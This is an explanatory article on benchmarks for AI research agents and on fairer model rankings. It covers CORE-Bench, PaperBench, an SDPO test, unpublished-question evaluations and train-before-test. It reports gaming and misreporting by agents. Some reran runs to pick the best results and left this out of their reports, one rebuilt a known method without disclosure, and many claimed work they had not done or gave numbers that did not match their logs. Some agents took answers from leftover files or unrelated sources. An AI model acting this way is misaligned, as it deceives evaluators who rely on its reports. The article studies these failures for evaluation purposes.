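A coding benchmark checks whether a program works, but a research benchmark also has to check where a result came from, because an agent can report the right number without doing the analysis. In a reproduction, the grader can compare the agent's answer with a known one. A replication is harder to grade because two correct rebuilds may share no code and give slightly different numbers. The grader therefore needs detailed criteria and some judgement.

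### Rerunning a study's code: CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench, which Zachary Siegel and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether an AI agent can rerun a study's code and reproduce its results. Its 45 test tasks come from Code Ocean, a website that hosts runnable code and data from studies. In the hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets the code, the data and a README file, but no instructions for setting up the software. In one task, the agent must identify which study group had the highest median value of a heart measurement. Many analyses involve randomness, so the grader accepts any numerical answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain 95% of new runs.

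The researcher Nicholas Carlini got close to a perfect score with Claude Code after correcting a few grading errors by hand. Nadgir and colleagues then searched agents' step-by-step logs for more faults. A language model flagged suspicious parts of the logs, and people checked every task that had failed or been flagged, looking for agents that had failed despite doing the work properly or passed without doing so.

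They found 15 faulty tasks, which had wrong answer keys, badly formed questions, grading errors or no possible solution. They also found 20 tasks with shortcuts, where an agent could read the answer from a file left by an earlier run without rerunning anything. Depending on how far the two groups overlap, between 20 and 35 of the 45 tasks had a problem. Weaker agents had not revealed most of these problems because they got stuck too early.

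The corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, ten of them new. Some of the repairs are trivial but affect scores. For example, the grader now accepts an unrounded number where the answer key gives a rounded one. The best agents still solved all or nearly all of the corrected benchmark.

To check whether the agents had simply adapted to the fields in CORE-Bench (computer science, medicine and social science), Nadgir and colleagues put together 19 tasks, mainly from engineering and physics, with two each from economics and computer science. Two of the 12 agents solved all 19, and the top five were again too close to separate. But the team had removed five tasks after finding faults in them through the logs of those agents' failures. Rechecking mainly the failures tends to raise scores, as it does when auditors recheck only the answers that disagree with a key. With only 19 tasks,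 even a perfect score is also compatible with a true success rate of about 83%.

The test for "too close to separate" is also lenient. Nadgir and colleagues replace the number of tasks n with √n, which treats 39 tasks as if they were about six. By that standard, agents scoring 100% and 88% might count as tied. But the leaders on v1.1 differed by one task, so an ordinary calculation with n = 39 wouldn't separate them either.

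### Why the scaffold mattered so much

These are the CORE-Bench v1.1 scores of three models in three scaffolds each. The reasoning settings vary within a row, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Its maker's scaffold | CORE-Agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% (Codex CLI) | 51.3% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 100% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% | 82.1% |

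One task shows how GPT-5.4 could do so much worse in CORE-Agent. The agent had to rerun a program that classifies data and report its accuracy measure. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a figure from a different experiment. In Codex CLI, the same model ran the program, which crashed because a file path was too long. The model found the cause, changed one setting and finished the task. Claude Opus 4.6 also encountered the broken links in CORE-Agent, but replaced them with working ones.

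The logs contain many similar cases. Agents got the right answer 95% of the time when they found the cause of an error and fixed it directly, but 68% of the time when they gave up on the original code and wrote their own version. They chose direct fixes in 82% of cases in Codex CLI and 49% in CORE-Agent. CORE-Agent also led models to read numbers off charts far more often. GPT-5.4 did this in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs and 1% of its Codex CLI runs. Reading a chart worked well after the code had run without errors, but only about half the time when the agent used it as a fallback.

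This is a correlation, and hard tasks probably cause both rewrites and failures. Nadgir and colleagues partly control for difficulty by looking only at the 26 tasks on which agents tried both approaches. The success rates on those tasks, 96% and 68%, were almost the same as the overall rates.

Scaffolds with equal totals can also differ on many individual tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks with each of two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but each scaffold solved six tasks that the other missed, and they shared only one failure. Some of this difference may be luck, since two runs of the same scaffold would also differ a little.

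### Is a saturated test still useful?

Developers usually replace a benchmark once the best models solve it. Nadgir and colleagues think this loses information, because agents with equal scores can differ in cost, reliability and usefulness to people. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 on its high setting each solved 38 of the 39 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost roughly 60% less. That saving matters more than a percentage point of accuracy to someone who wants to rerun a thousand studies.

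To measure reliability, five agents were run five more times each and asked for a confidence level after every task. The agents that were more accurate on average also gave more consistent results. But they succeeded 93% of the time and reported an average confidence of only 32%. No agent's confidence ratings separated its successes from its failures better than chance, so a user would still have to check everything.

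To find out how much agents help people, five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 machine-learning and social-science papers. They used a GPT-5.4 agent in 25 sessions and no generative AI in another 25, in random order. The sessions without AI took 2.11 times as long. The true ratio may be higher, because five of them hit the three-hour limit, while none of the sessions with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did all the work after someone started it.

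The evaluators were co-authors and knew when they had help, which could have affected how fast they worked. There was also no verified answer to check against, so the study measures speed better than correctness. Because it used new papers, it supports studying agents at work more than it supports keeping these 39 tasks. The comparisons of cost and reliability do use the 39 tasks, and are only as sound as those tasks, because an agent that has memorised an answer will also cost little to run and give consistent results.

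### Rebuilding a study: PaperBench

PaperBench tests whether an agent can rebuild a study from its description. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, chose 20 machine-learning papers that had won prominent places at ICML 2024, a leading conference. OpenAI, where they worked, wanted a measure of how far AI could carry out AI research by itself. An attempt goes through these steps:

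1. The agent gets the paper and a page of clarifications from its authors. It may use the web but not the authors' own code or anyone else's replication.
2. It writes all the code for the experiments, plus a single script that runs everything.
3. The evaluators copy this code to a fresh computer and run the script there, for up to 12 hours. The results therefore have to come from the submitted code, and numbers that the agent merely left in a file don't count.
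4. A language model, the judge, marks the submission against a rubric that the agent has never seen.
5. The marks combine into a score for that paper, and the benchmark score is the average over all 20 papers.

The rubrics contain 8,316 criteria in total. Each rubric took several weeks to write with help from one of the paper's authors, and the writers kept splitting requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. Some criteria are met if the code looks right, some if a particular experiment ran, and some if the results match the paper's.

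The criteria form a tree, with a weight on every branch. Suppose a paper has a main experiment with weight 3 and a smaller one with weight 1:

| Experiment | Criterion | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | The code implements the new method correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Main | The experiment ran | 1 | 1 |
| Main | The new method wins by about the reported margin | 2 | 0 |
| Smaller | The code is correct | 1 | 1 |
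| Smaller | The experiment ran | 1 | 0 |
| Smaller | The result matches the paper | 2 | 0 |

The main experiment scores (1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5 and the smaller one scores (1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25. The whole submission then scores

(3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25)/4 ≈ 44%

although it reproduced neither finding. Getting the main result right would add 37.5 points, and getting the smaller experiment's code wrong would cost about 6. The partial credit is deliberate, because it lets the benchmark register progress long before an agent can rebuild a whole paper. But a score of 44% should not be read as "44% of the findings held up".

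The published scores are from early 2025 and describe models far weaker than today's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 21.0% and o1 second with 13.2%. Most models stopped early, so Starace and colleagues also tried a scaffold that made them keep working until time ran out. With this scaffold, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%, so the order of the two models reversed, much as it did with CORE-Agent. People who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% on three of the papers after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. The human score is the best of three attempts, and participants could use AI assistants.

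For judging how a model would do on other papers, the effective sample size is closer to the 20 papers than to the 8,316 requirements. Starace and colleagues argue that having only 20 papers is less of a limitation than it seems, since the agent has to meet thousands of separate requirements. The requirements are marked separately, but those within a paper are closely connected, so an agent that can't load the data may fail hundreds of them at once. The rubrics also vary greatly in size, from 94 entries to 2,551.

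One 12-hour attempt by o1 cost about $400, or $8,000 for the full set, so a cheaper version skips the rerun and grades only the code. o1 scored 43.4% on that version. Its scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, which suggests that grading the code alone is a poor way to predict the result of the full test.

### How accurate is an AI judge?

An expert took tens of hours to mark one PaperBench submission by hand. The benchmark's judge, built on the model o3-mini, did it for about $66. To test the judge, Starace and colleagues compared its marks with human marks on partial replications of five papers.

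They report an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the criteria passed by the judge that people also passed, and recall is the share of those passed by people that the judge also passed. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

o3-mini had 0.83 on all three. Random marking got an F1 of 0.49, GPT-4o got 0.73, and o1 got 0.84 at more than twelve times o3-mini's price.

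It isn't obvious what an error rate of 17% does to a benchmark score. Suppose that the judge is wrong about 17% of the time, both on criteria that a submission meets and on criteria that it doesn't. If t is the true share of criteria met, the expected score is

0.83t + 0.17(1 − t) = 0.17 + 0.66t

An agent that achieved nothing would get 17%, one whose true score is 20% would get about 30%, and one whose true score is 40% would get about 43%. The agents would still rank in the same order, but the gap between the last two would shrink from 20 points to 13.

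In practice, the judge's errors are not this uniform. GPT-4o and o3-mini scored below 5% as agents, so the judge can't have passed 17% of what they failed. This is partly because a submission without a run script automatically gets zero for execution and results. The judge probably makes most of its mistakes on submissions that are nearly right, and those are the ones that matter once agents improve.

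People produced the five test replications, either from scratch or by altering the authors' code, and agents may make different mistakes. The judge reads only the ten files it selects as most relevant to a criterion, so it can miss correct code elsewhere. When it checks whether results match, it reads the run script and the output but not the rest of the source code. A program that printed memorized numbers might pass that check, though it should fail the criteria for which the judge reads the code. Starace and colleagues recommend testing judges on submissions designed to fool them.

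### Other ways to check a rebuilt study

Some benchmarks mostly avoid the need for a judge. AutoExperiment (2025) deletes some functions from a study's working code, and the agent has to write them again from the paper's description and reproduce the original results. This task falls between rerunning a study's code and rebuilding it. The complete code proves that the task is possible and supplies the right answer. Agents' success fell quickly as the number of deleted functions grew. However, an agent can get the right result with a faulty replacement function if that function has little effect on the result.

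ReplicationBench, also from 2025, uses astrophysics papers because astronomers publish much of their data and an agent can work on it without a laboratory. The papers' authors helped turn each study into tasks with a key result to match. The best models scored under 20% when it was released.

In PRBench, a 2026 benchmark of 30 physics papers, experts from Peking University first reproduced each study. This check is valuable because published papers often leave out details that nobody could guess. The best agent averaged 34% at release, but no agent got a whole task right, so that score too came from partial credit.

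PaperBench has no equivalent demonstration that a perfect score is possible. Clarifications from the papers' authors fill many gaps, but Starace and colleagues found that these authors' code was often incomplete or contained bugs. If some of the 8,316 criteria can't be met within the benchmark's limits, the highest achievable score is below 100%, and an evaluator could mistake that ceiling for a limit of the models.

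### Why published papers leak their answers

All of these benchmarks use published research, so the answers are already public. The agent in PaperBench can read the results it is supposed to obtain. The evaluators could blank out the numbers, but the same numbers may also appear in a talk, a review or a later paper that uses them for comparison. The authors' code is also online for nearly every paper in PaperBench.

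Rules can stop an agent from looking these things up. Starace and colleagues searched the logs for forbidden websites and gave 10 of 646 runs a score of zero. But rules can't remove what a model learned from its training data. The papers were recent in 2025, so this was probably a minor problem then, but Starace and colleagues warned that it could inflate the scores of later models, which are the ones people now want to test.

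Rerunning the submitted code helps only a little here. It proves that the code produces the result, but a model that has memorized the original solution to a difficult step will produce working code more easily than one that has to solve the step itself. If the benchmark is supposed to show that AI can do new research, solving such steps is the most important ability to test.

### A training method the models had not seen

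*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose SDPO because the discovery was too recent for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to have seen the SDPO paper in training. Each model had to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

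The score is the share of the human improvement that the model achieved:

(model's method − existing method)/(SDPO − existing method)

For instance, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would get 15%. Sol got 15%, lowered from 35% because its method made training much slower. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The models' own reports made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, which is like submitting 20 versions to a leaderboard. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Both reports also made the methods sound newer than they were. An evaluator who relied on the reports would have drawn the wrong conclusion, so the Epoch AI researchers had to check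 the runs themselves.

Two newer models, which probably had the SDPO paper in their training data, came out while the researchers were finishing the study. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not disclose this, but it had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but stopped after several experiments with disappointing results. Neither model matched the original paper's results, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's full text.

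The contaminated runs are useful as a control. Models that knew the answer also fell short, so at least part of the difficulty lies in carrying out the work, though the test doesn't show how much. If knowing the answer had been enough, the low scores of Sol and Fable 5 would have reflected a lack of ideas. The test also covers only one discovery, SDPO, which may have been unusually hard to find or unusually good.

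It also went out of date within months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that such abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

### Questions whose answers are unpublished

A surer way to keep the answer out of the training data is to use an unpublished study. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call this a shadow evaluation. They took the research questions of two papers under review at NeurIPS, another leading conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other concerned how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, GPU time and full web access to write a paper on each. The researchers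 who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would any submission.

The reviewers gave the agent's papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and several crashes, and its first ideas resembled the authors'. But it tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them when they failed, and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". The agent spent less than half of its budget on each paper. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, had nearly all the same problems, so neither the model nor the scaffold alone explains them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise places Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

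Reviewers who have spent months on a question can spot a bad shortcut that an ordinary referee would miss. They may also prefer their own approach, and these reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Ordinary reviewing isn't very reliable either. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues could reduce the bias by having a human team study the same question and not telling the reviewers who wrote which paper. The scores were so low, however, that bias probably didn't change the verdict.

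The study also included AI reviewers. The agent sent its drafts to a copy of itself with instructions to review them strictly. Over some fifteen rounds this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one or rejected that too. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended acceptance of early drafts, and the agent gave that opinion too much weight. A judge needs to be tested on both good and bad work, as PaperBench's judge was with its mixture of met and unmet criteria.

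### Combining unpublished questions with rubrics

Two papers are too few to rank models. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test that combines unpublished questions with marking like PaperBench's. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. One would test how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. Nobody knows the answer, so the scientists listed the conditions a convincing paper would have to meet.

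Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics from these conditions, and the scientists made 112 edits to the drafts. The agents see all the conditions in advance, whereas agents in PaperBench don't see the rubric. A submission passes only if it meets every condition for honesty, completeness and scientific success. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers passed, and 114 failed the honesty check, most often because the agent claimed work it hadn't done or gave numbers that didn't match its own logs.

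A judge's mistakes matter much more when a submission must meet every condition than when its score is an average. Suppose a rubric has 50 conditions, and the judge has a 2% chance of wrongly failing each one that a submission meets. A submission that meets all 50 would then pass with a probability of only 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%. The same judge would give it about 98% on a PaperBench-style average. Lee and colleagues have the judge mark everything four times, which reduces random mistakes but not consistent ones.

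The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents. Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, on 6, Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, and the other six agents on none. Astra may be the most careful agent, but it may also have been more lenient towards work that resembles its own. A second judge from another company would help to separate the two explanations, and outsiders can try this because the submissions and logs are public.

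Lee and colleagues' honesty results seem to conflict with those of Kirgis and colleagues, who read the logs and found no significant cheating. Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, which failed Lee and colleagues' honesty check on all 15 of its papers. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies define dishonesty. Kirgis and colleagues looked for experiments or data that the agent had hidden or misrepresented to make its conclusion more attractive. Lee and colleagues also count unverifiable claims and mismatches between a paper and its code, and a single one is enough to fail, so a paper can fail through carelessness alone.

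It is also uncertain whether anyone could have passed. In a reproduction benchmark, somebody has already obtained the result, but some of the research directions here may not work, such as finding a faster method of choosing which measurements to take. About half of the directions are exploratory, and a well-supported negative answer might satisfy those. For the rest, an attempt by human experts would show whether agents score zero because of their own limits or because of the questions.

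Unpublished questions soon become public and have to be replaced. One of the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues used is already public, and so are all 15 follow-up directions. The team plans to repeat its evaluations regularly, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, and will need new papers and willing authors each time. Later tests will use different questions, so a change in grades could come from the papers as well as the models.

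## The case for giving every model the same preparation

Keeping questions unpublished doesn't stop a developer from practising on similar ones. Moritz Hardt's group (Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues) assumes that training on the test task "cannot be effectively detected, disallowed, or disincentivized", so it wants evaluators to give every model the same practice before testing it. The group compares the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared than the rest. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

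### How newer models lost their lead

The proposal grew out of a study of 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Base models have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training that makes a chatbot. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the 56 models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around then, developers' reports began to mention practices such as mixing instructions and answers into the training text, or choosing the text by its effect on benchmark scores.

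Newer models may do better just because their developers used more computing power, so the study compared models at equal compute. It estimated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. By this measure Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, used about as much compute as the much larger Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion. The researchers then fitted the equation

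accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

where r is the score from guessing, C is compute, c marks the point at which models start to beat guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. α is the gain from extra compute, and θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Next, the researchers gave all 56 models brief further training (fine-tuning) on the same material: about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and the gap between them almost vanished. On MMLU it stayed at about half a point even when the researchers chose the best training settings for the newer models only.

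They also created a gap on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the older models. They compared the copies with the originals, then gave both groups the practice material.

| Comparison | Gap before equal practice | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without practice, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

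So giving every model the same preparation can remove a lead that is known to come from practice, and it also changes rankings. On MMLU, models moved 4.8 places on average, and one moved 16. Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 models looked far better than the Pythia models, which scored no better than guessing. Afterwards, the two families did about equally well for their compute.

Another experiment makes it unlikely that memorised answers also contributed to the newer models' lead on MMLU. It used ARC and HellaSwag, which test school-level knowledge and common sense. Evaluators normally score these benchmarks by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this method. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and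 11 on HellaSwag, on the same questions. When they scored MMLU by the continuation method, the newer models' lead shrank to 0.8 points. Newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but didn't necessarily know more.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because working through 600,000 mathematics problems is a normal way to get better at mathematics. The experiment shows that the newer models led because they had training the older ones lacked. Someone who wants a model to solve word problems might still be right to prefer a model that has already had that training. The experiment didn't measure whether the gain carries over to other mathematics, so it can't show how much of the lead was tuning.

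Practice also helps on questions that models probably haven't seen. GPQA's makers restrict access to its questions to prevent contamination, yet newer models led on it by 1.4 points at equal compute. After practice on other multiple-choice questions the lead was 0.2 points. (All the scores were close to guessing, so even the first gap is small in absolute terms.)

### Training before testing

Zhang and colleagues turned the adjustment into a general procedure, which they call train-before-test:

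1. Choose a benchmark that has its own training questions, separate from the test questions.
2. Fine-tune a copy of each model on the training questions, going through them five times. Do this at three different learning rates, which set how strongly each example changes the model.
3. Keep the version that does best on a third set of questions, reserved for this choice.
4. Score that version on the test questions and rank the models.
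5. Go back to the original models for the next benchmark.

The comparison covered 61 models, none with more than 14 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one separately for 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning raised the average Kendall's τ between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, meaning that two benchmarks put 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, had been the outlier, but its average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

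Chance doesn't explain the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues treated two models as tied unless their scores differed significantly, τ still rose from 0.58 to 0.77. Their choice of benchmarks may have made the improvement look a little larger. They dropped five candidates on which over a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning, and the method might have done badly on those. But they also dropped one whose original ranking disagreed with nearly all the others, which made the starting agreement look higher than it was.

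Fine-tuning might also create the agreement instead of revealing it. Zhang and colleagues checked this by measuring perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, on Wikipedia articles, forum questions and research abstracts from 2025, which were newer than all the models. For base models, the perplexity ranking before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78, so the agreement seems to reflect something the models already had. For instruction-trained models, τ was only 0.51, presumably because instruction training makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text while making it better at answering questions.

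### One number for each model

If benchmarks agree on the order of the models, it may be possible to summarise each model with a single number. Zhang and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis, which amounts to finding the best fit for the rule

score ≈ benchmark's average + benchmark's weight × model's strength

Suppose models A, B and C have strengths of 1, 0 and −1. On a science test with an average of 60% and a weight of 10, the rule predicts scores of 70%, 60% and 50%. On a mathematics test with an average of 40% and a weight of 20, it predicts 60%, 40% and 20%. If the real scores matched these predictions, both tests would rank the models the same way, and one number per model would be enough to predict its score on each test.

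When models were tested as released, the best single number accounted for 70% of the variance in scores. After equal preparation, it accounted for 86%, reducing the unexplained share from 30% to 14%. Zhang and colleagues think much of the unexplained variance comes from unequal preparation, whereas other researchers have often attributed it to specific abilities, such as reasoning or coding.

What does the number measure? It rises with the compute used in training, and the 61 models differed enormously in size. The largest had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and a model that much bigger will usually win at almost anything. When models are of similar size, benchmarks agree much less:

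| Models compared | τ as released | τ after equal preparation | Pairs in the same order after preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 88% |
| 2 to 3 billion parameters | 0.45 | 0.70 | 85% |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 | 71% |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 | 64% |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 | 72% |

Zhang and colleagues say this is to be expected, since grouping models by size removes the main difference between them. That is true, and preparation still helped in every group. But people often choose between models of about the same size, and for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 64% isn't much better than the 50% expected from two unrelated rankings. The Yi models, most of which used similar amounts of compute, show the same limit, as their single number accounted for only 67% of the variance after preparation.

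### Preparation without a training set

Many newer benchmarks have no training questions. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, propose a method that needs only one question with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely:

1. The model repeatedly answers the one labelled question and earns a reward when it is right. This mostly teaches it the format.
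2. The model then gets the benchmark's questions without the answers, and attempts each one 32 times. Its most common answer earns the reward. If 18 attempts say 7, nine say 6 and the rest vary, then training makes 7 more likely, even if 7 is wrong.
3. The evaluator scores the model against the real answer key.

The labelled question can be essential. On a benchmark of hospital cases, Wang and Heckel skipped the first step for one small model, and it learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. Giving the same answer every time guaranteed a majority, so the model always earned the reward, but its accuracy was 25%. The method worked much better with both steps, and raised the accuracy of the medical model MedGemma-3-4B from 69.4% to 86%.

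Wang and Heckel's main experiment compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight base model, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. In published results, these versions beat the base model by 27 points on average. After Wang and Heckel prepared all the models in the same way, the gap nearly disappeared, and the base model scored higher than several of the fine-tuned versions. They conclude that many of the reported gains came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

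DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its advantage. It had learned from the worked solutions of a much stronger model, a technique called distillation, which seems to have taught it something that brief practice couldn't. This exception also shows that giving every model the same preparation doesn't make them all equal.

Since the models practise on the actual test questions, they could overfit, improving on those questions and no others. To check, Wang and Heckel randomly split the 500 problems of MATH-500, trained models on 250 and tested them on the other 250. The models scored only slightly lower on the unseen half than on the half they had trained on.

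Splitting a benchmark into practice and test halves rules out much overfitting during practice, but not earlier contamination. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and often gave the right answer to a question it had only partly seen. On a set of newer problems it completed none. If the model had memorised problems from both halves of MATH-500, a split between them couldn't reveal it. Models derived from it would have the same problems memorised, and practice might bring all their scores closer together partly by helping them reproduce the answers. Wu and colleagues also found that even training with random rewards raised the Qwen model's score on MATH-500, but gave no reliable improvement on freshly generated arithmetic.

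Memorization is probably not the whole explanation. Wang and Heckel also found small gaps on AIME 2025, and Qwen could not complete any of those problems when given the first 60%. But that test has only 30 problems, so a single score has a standard error of up to 9 points. Results from a Llama model add support, as its fine-tuned version led the base model by 49 points on MATH-500 before equal preparation and by 6 points after. Repeating the Qwen experiment on a few hundred problems written after the model's release would provide stronger evidence.

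Training with the majority reward may also even out differences in reliability. Suppose one model gets every problem right in 20 of 32 attempts and another in 31 of 32, giving direct scores of 63% and 97%. For both, the right answer is the most common one, so this training would push both towards 100%. The two models can solve the same problems, but before the training, anyone who asks only once is much better off with the second. Some of the 27 points may have been this kind of reliability, which is worth having even if it isn't a new ability to reason.

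### Which practice material is fair

Equal preparation works only if the material suits the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that their multiple-choice practice cut the newer models' lead on MMLU-Pro from 3.6 points to only 2.4. They suspected this was because MMLU-Pro offers ten options and most of the practice questions had four. When they reduced the test questions to four options, practice cut the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the remaining lead was no longer statistically significant. The material doesn't have to be very close to the test, though. Practice meant for MMLU also removed most of the gap on the reformatted versions of ARC and HellaSwag.

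The choice of training material matters more for reasoning problems. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections, and its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points. With their own method, the score varied by less than one point when they changed the labelled question. The comparison favours their method, since swapping one question is a much smaller change than swapping a whole collection. Because all models in a ranking would normally get the same material, the variation matters mainly if it changes their order, which one model's scores can't show. Zhang and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers publish suitable training questions, which would at least give evaluators a common standard.

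Good practice material could also discourage developers from preparing their models for the benchmark themselves. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats benchmarking as a game in which the benchmark's designer sets the rules and competing developers then decide how much to spend on raising their scores. Suppose two models would score 60% and 65% without practice, and full practice adds 10 points. On an ordinary leaderboard, the weaker model's developer can win 70% to 65% by giving it full practice, so the stronger model's developer has to do the same. If the evaluator gives both models full practice, they score 70% and 75% whatever their developers did beforehand, so developers have no reason to spend money on practice in advance. This requires the evaluator's practice to be thorough enough that earlier practice adds nothing to the score, as was apparently the case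 on MMLU and GSM8K.

### Larger models and longer tasks

The evidence comes mostly from small models and short questions. On 22 of the 24 benchmarks in the train-before-test experiment, the evaluator only compared the probabilities the model assigned to given answers. None of the 24 tested agents or asked for working software. Wang and Heckel extend the approach to mathematical reasoning, but say that a majority reward doesn't suit code, because agreement between attempts is a poor sign that a program is correct. They haven't yet tried the approach on tasks with many steps.

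Equal preparation might matter more or less for larger models. Newer models gained little from the extra practice because they had already had so much. If all the leading developers now prepare their models thoroughly for the same tests, equal preparation may change the ranking very little, and the remaining disagreements between benchmarks would need another explanation. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) covers base models of up to a trillion parameters without fine-tuning them. It measures how often a model gives the better of two answers a higher probability, and compares this with the scores of the developer's finished version. But developers finish their models in different ways, so those scores again reflect both potential and unequal preparation.

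Outsiders usually can't fine-tune the strongest proprietary models, because that requires changing the models' parameters. Zhang and colleagues reply that "the problem is with the model provider", and that a leaderboard of this kind would give companies a reason to make fine-tuning easier. The providers may be at fault, but that doesn't help anyone who has to compare those models today. A weaker form of preparation, putting a few worked examples in the prompt, is possible with any model. With five examples, the average τ in Zhang and colleagues' experiment rose from 0.52 to 0.61, a little over a third of the improvement from fine-tuning.

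Cost is a smaller obstacle. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours on H100 chips to fine-tune their models and about 400 to test them. For one small model on GSM8K, Wang and Heckel put the total cost of fine-tuning and testing at 32 times that of direct testing when using ordinary fine-tuning, and 6.6 times when using their method. Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators could save money by using fewer benchmarks, because a ranking from one would carry over to the others. The results for models of similar size suggest that this would be safe mainly when the models are far apart.

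### Potential and the model as released

Most people use a model as its developer released it, and for them good preparation is part of the product. Hardt's group accepts this. Zhang, in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, recommends direct scores to people who want to know what works best immediately, and train-before-test to those who plan to adapt a model to their own data. The group's leaderboard, LM-Harmony, is meant for the second use. Train-before-test should also help a developer decide which of several half-trained versions of a model to continue with.

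Zhang and colleagues nevertheless think that ordinary users can benefit. They point out that no benchmark matches a real job exactly, so every user depends on rankings that carry over from one task to another, and direct rankings carry over badly even within one subject. But the τ of 0.76 is for models that had been fine-tuned for both of the benchmarks being compared. A company that gives a model an unfamiliar job without any fine-tuning needs to know how well the model will do, and a high rank after fine-tuning for another task may not predict that.

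## The case for combining many benchmarks into one scale

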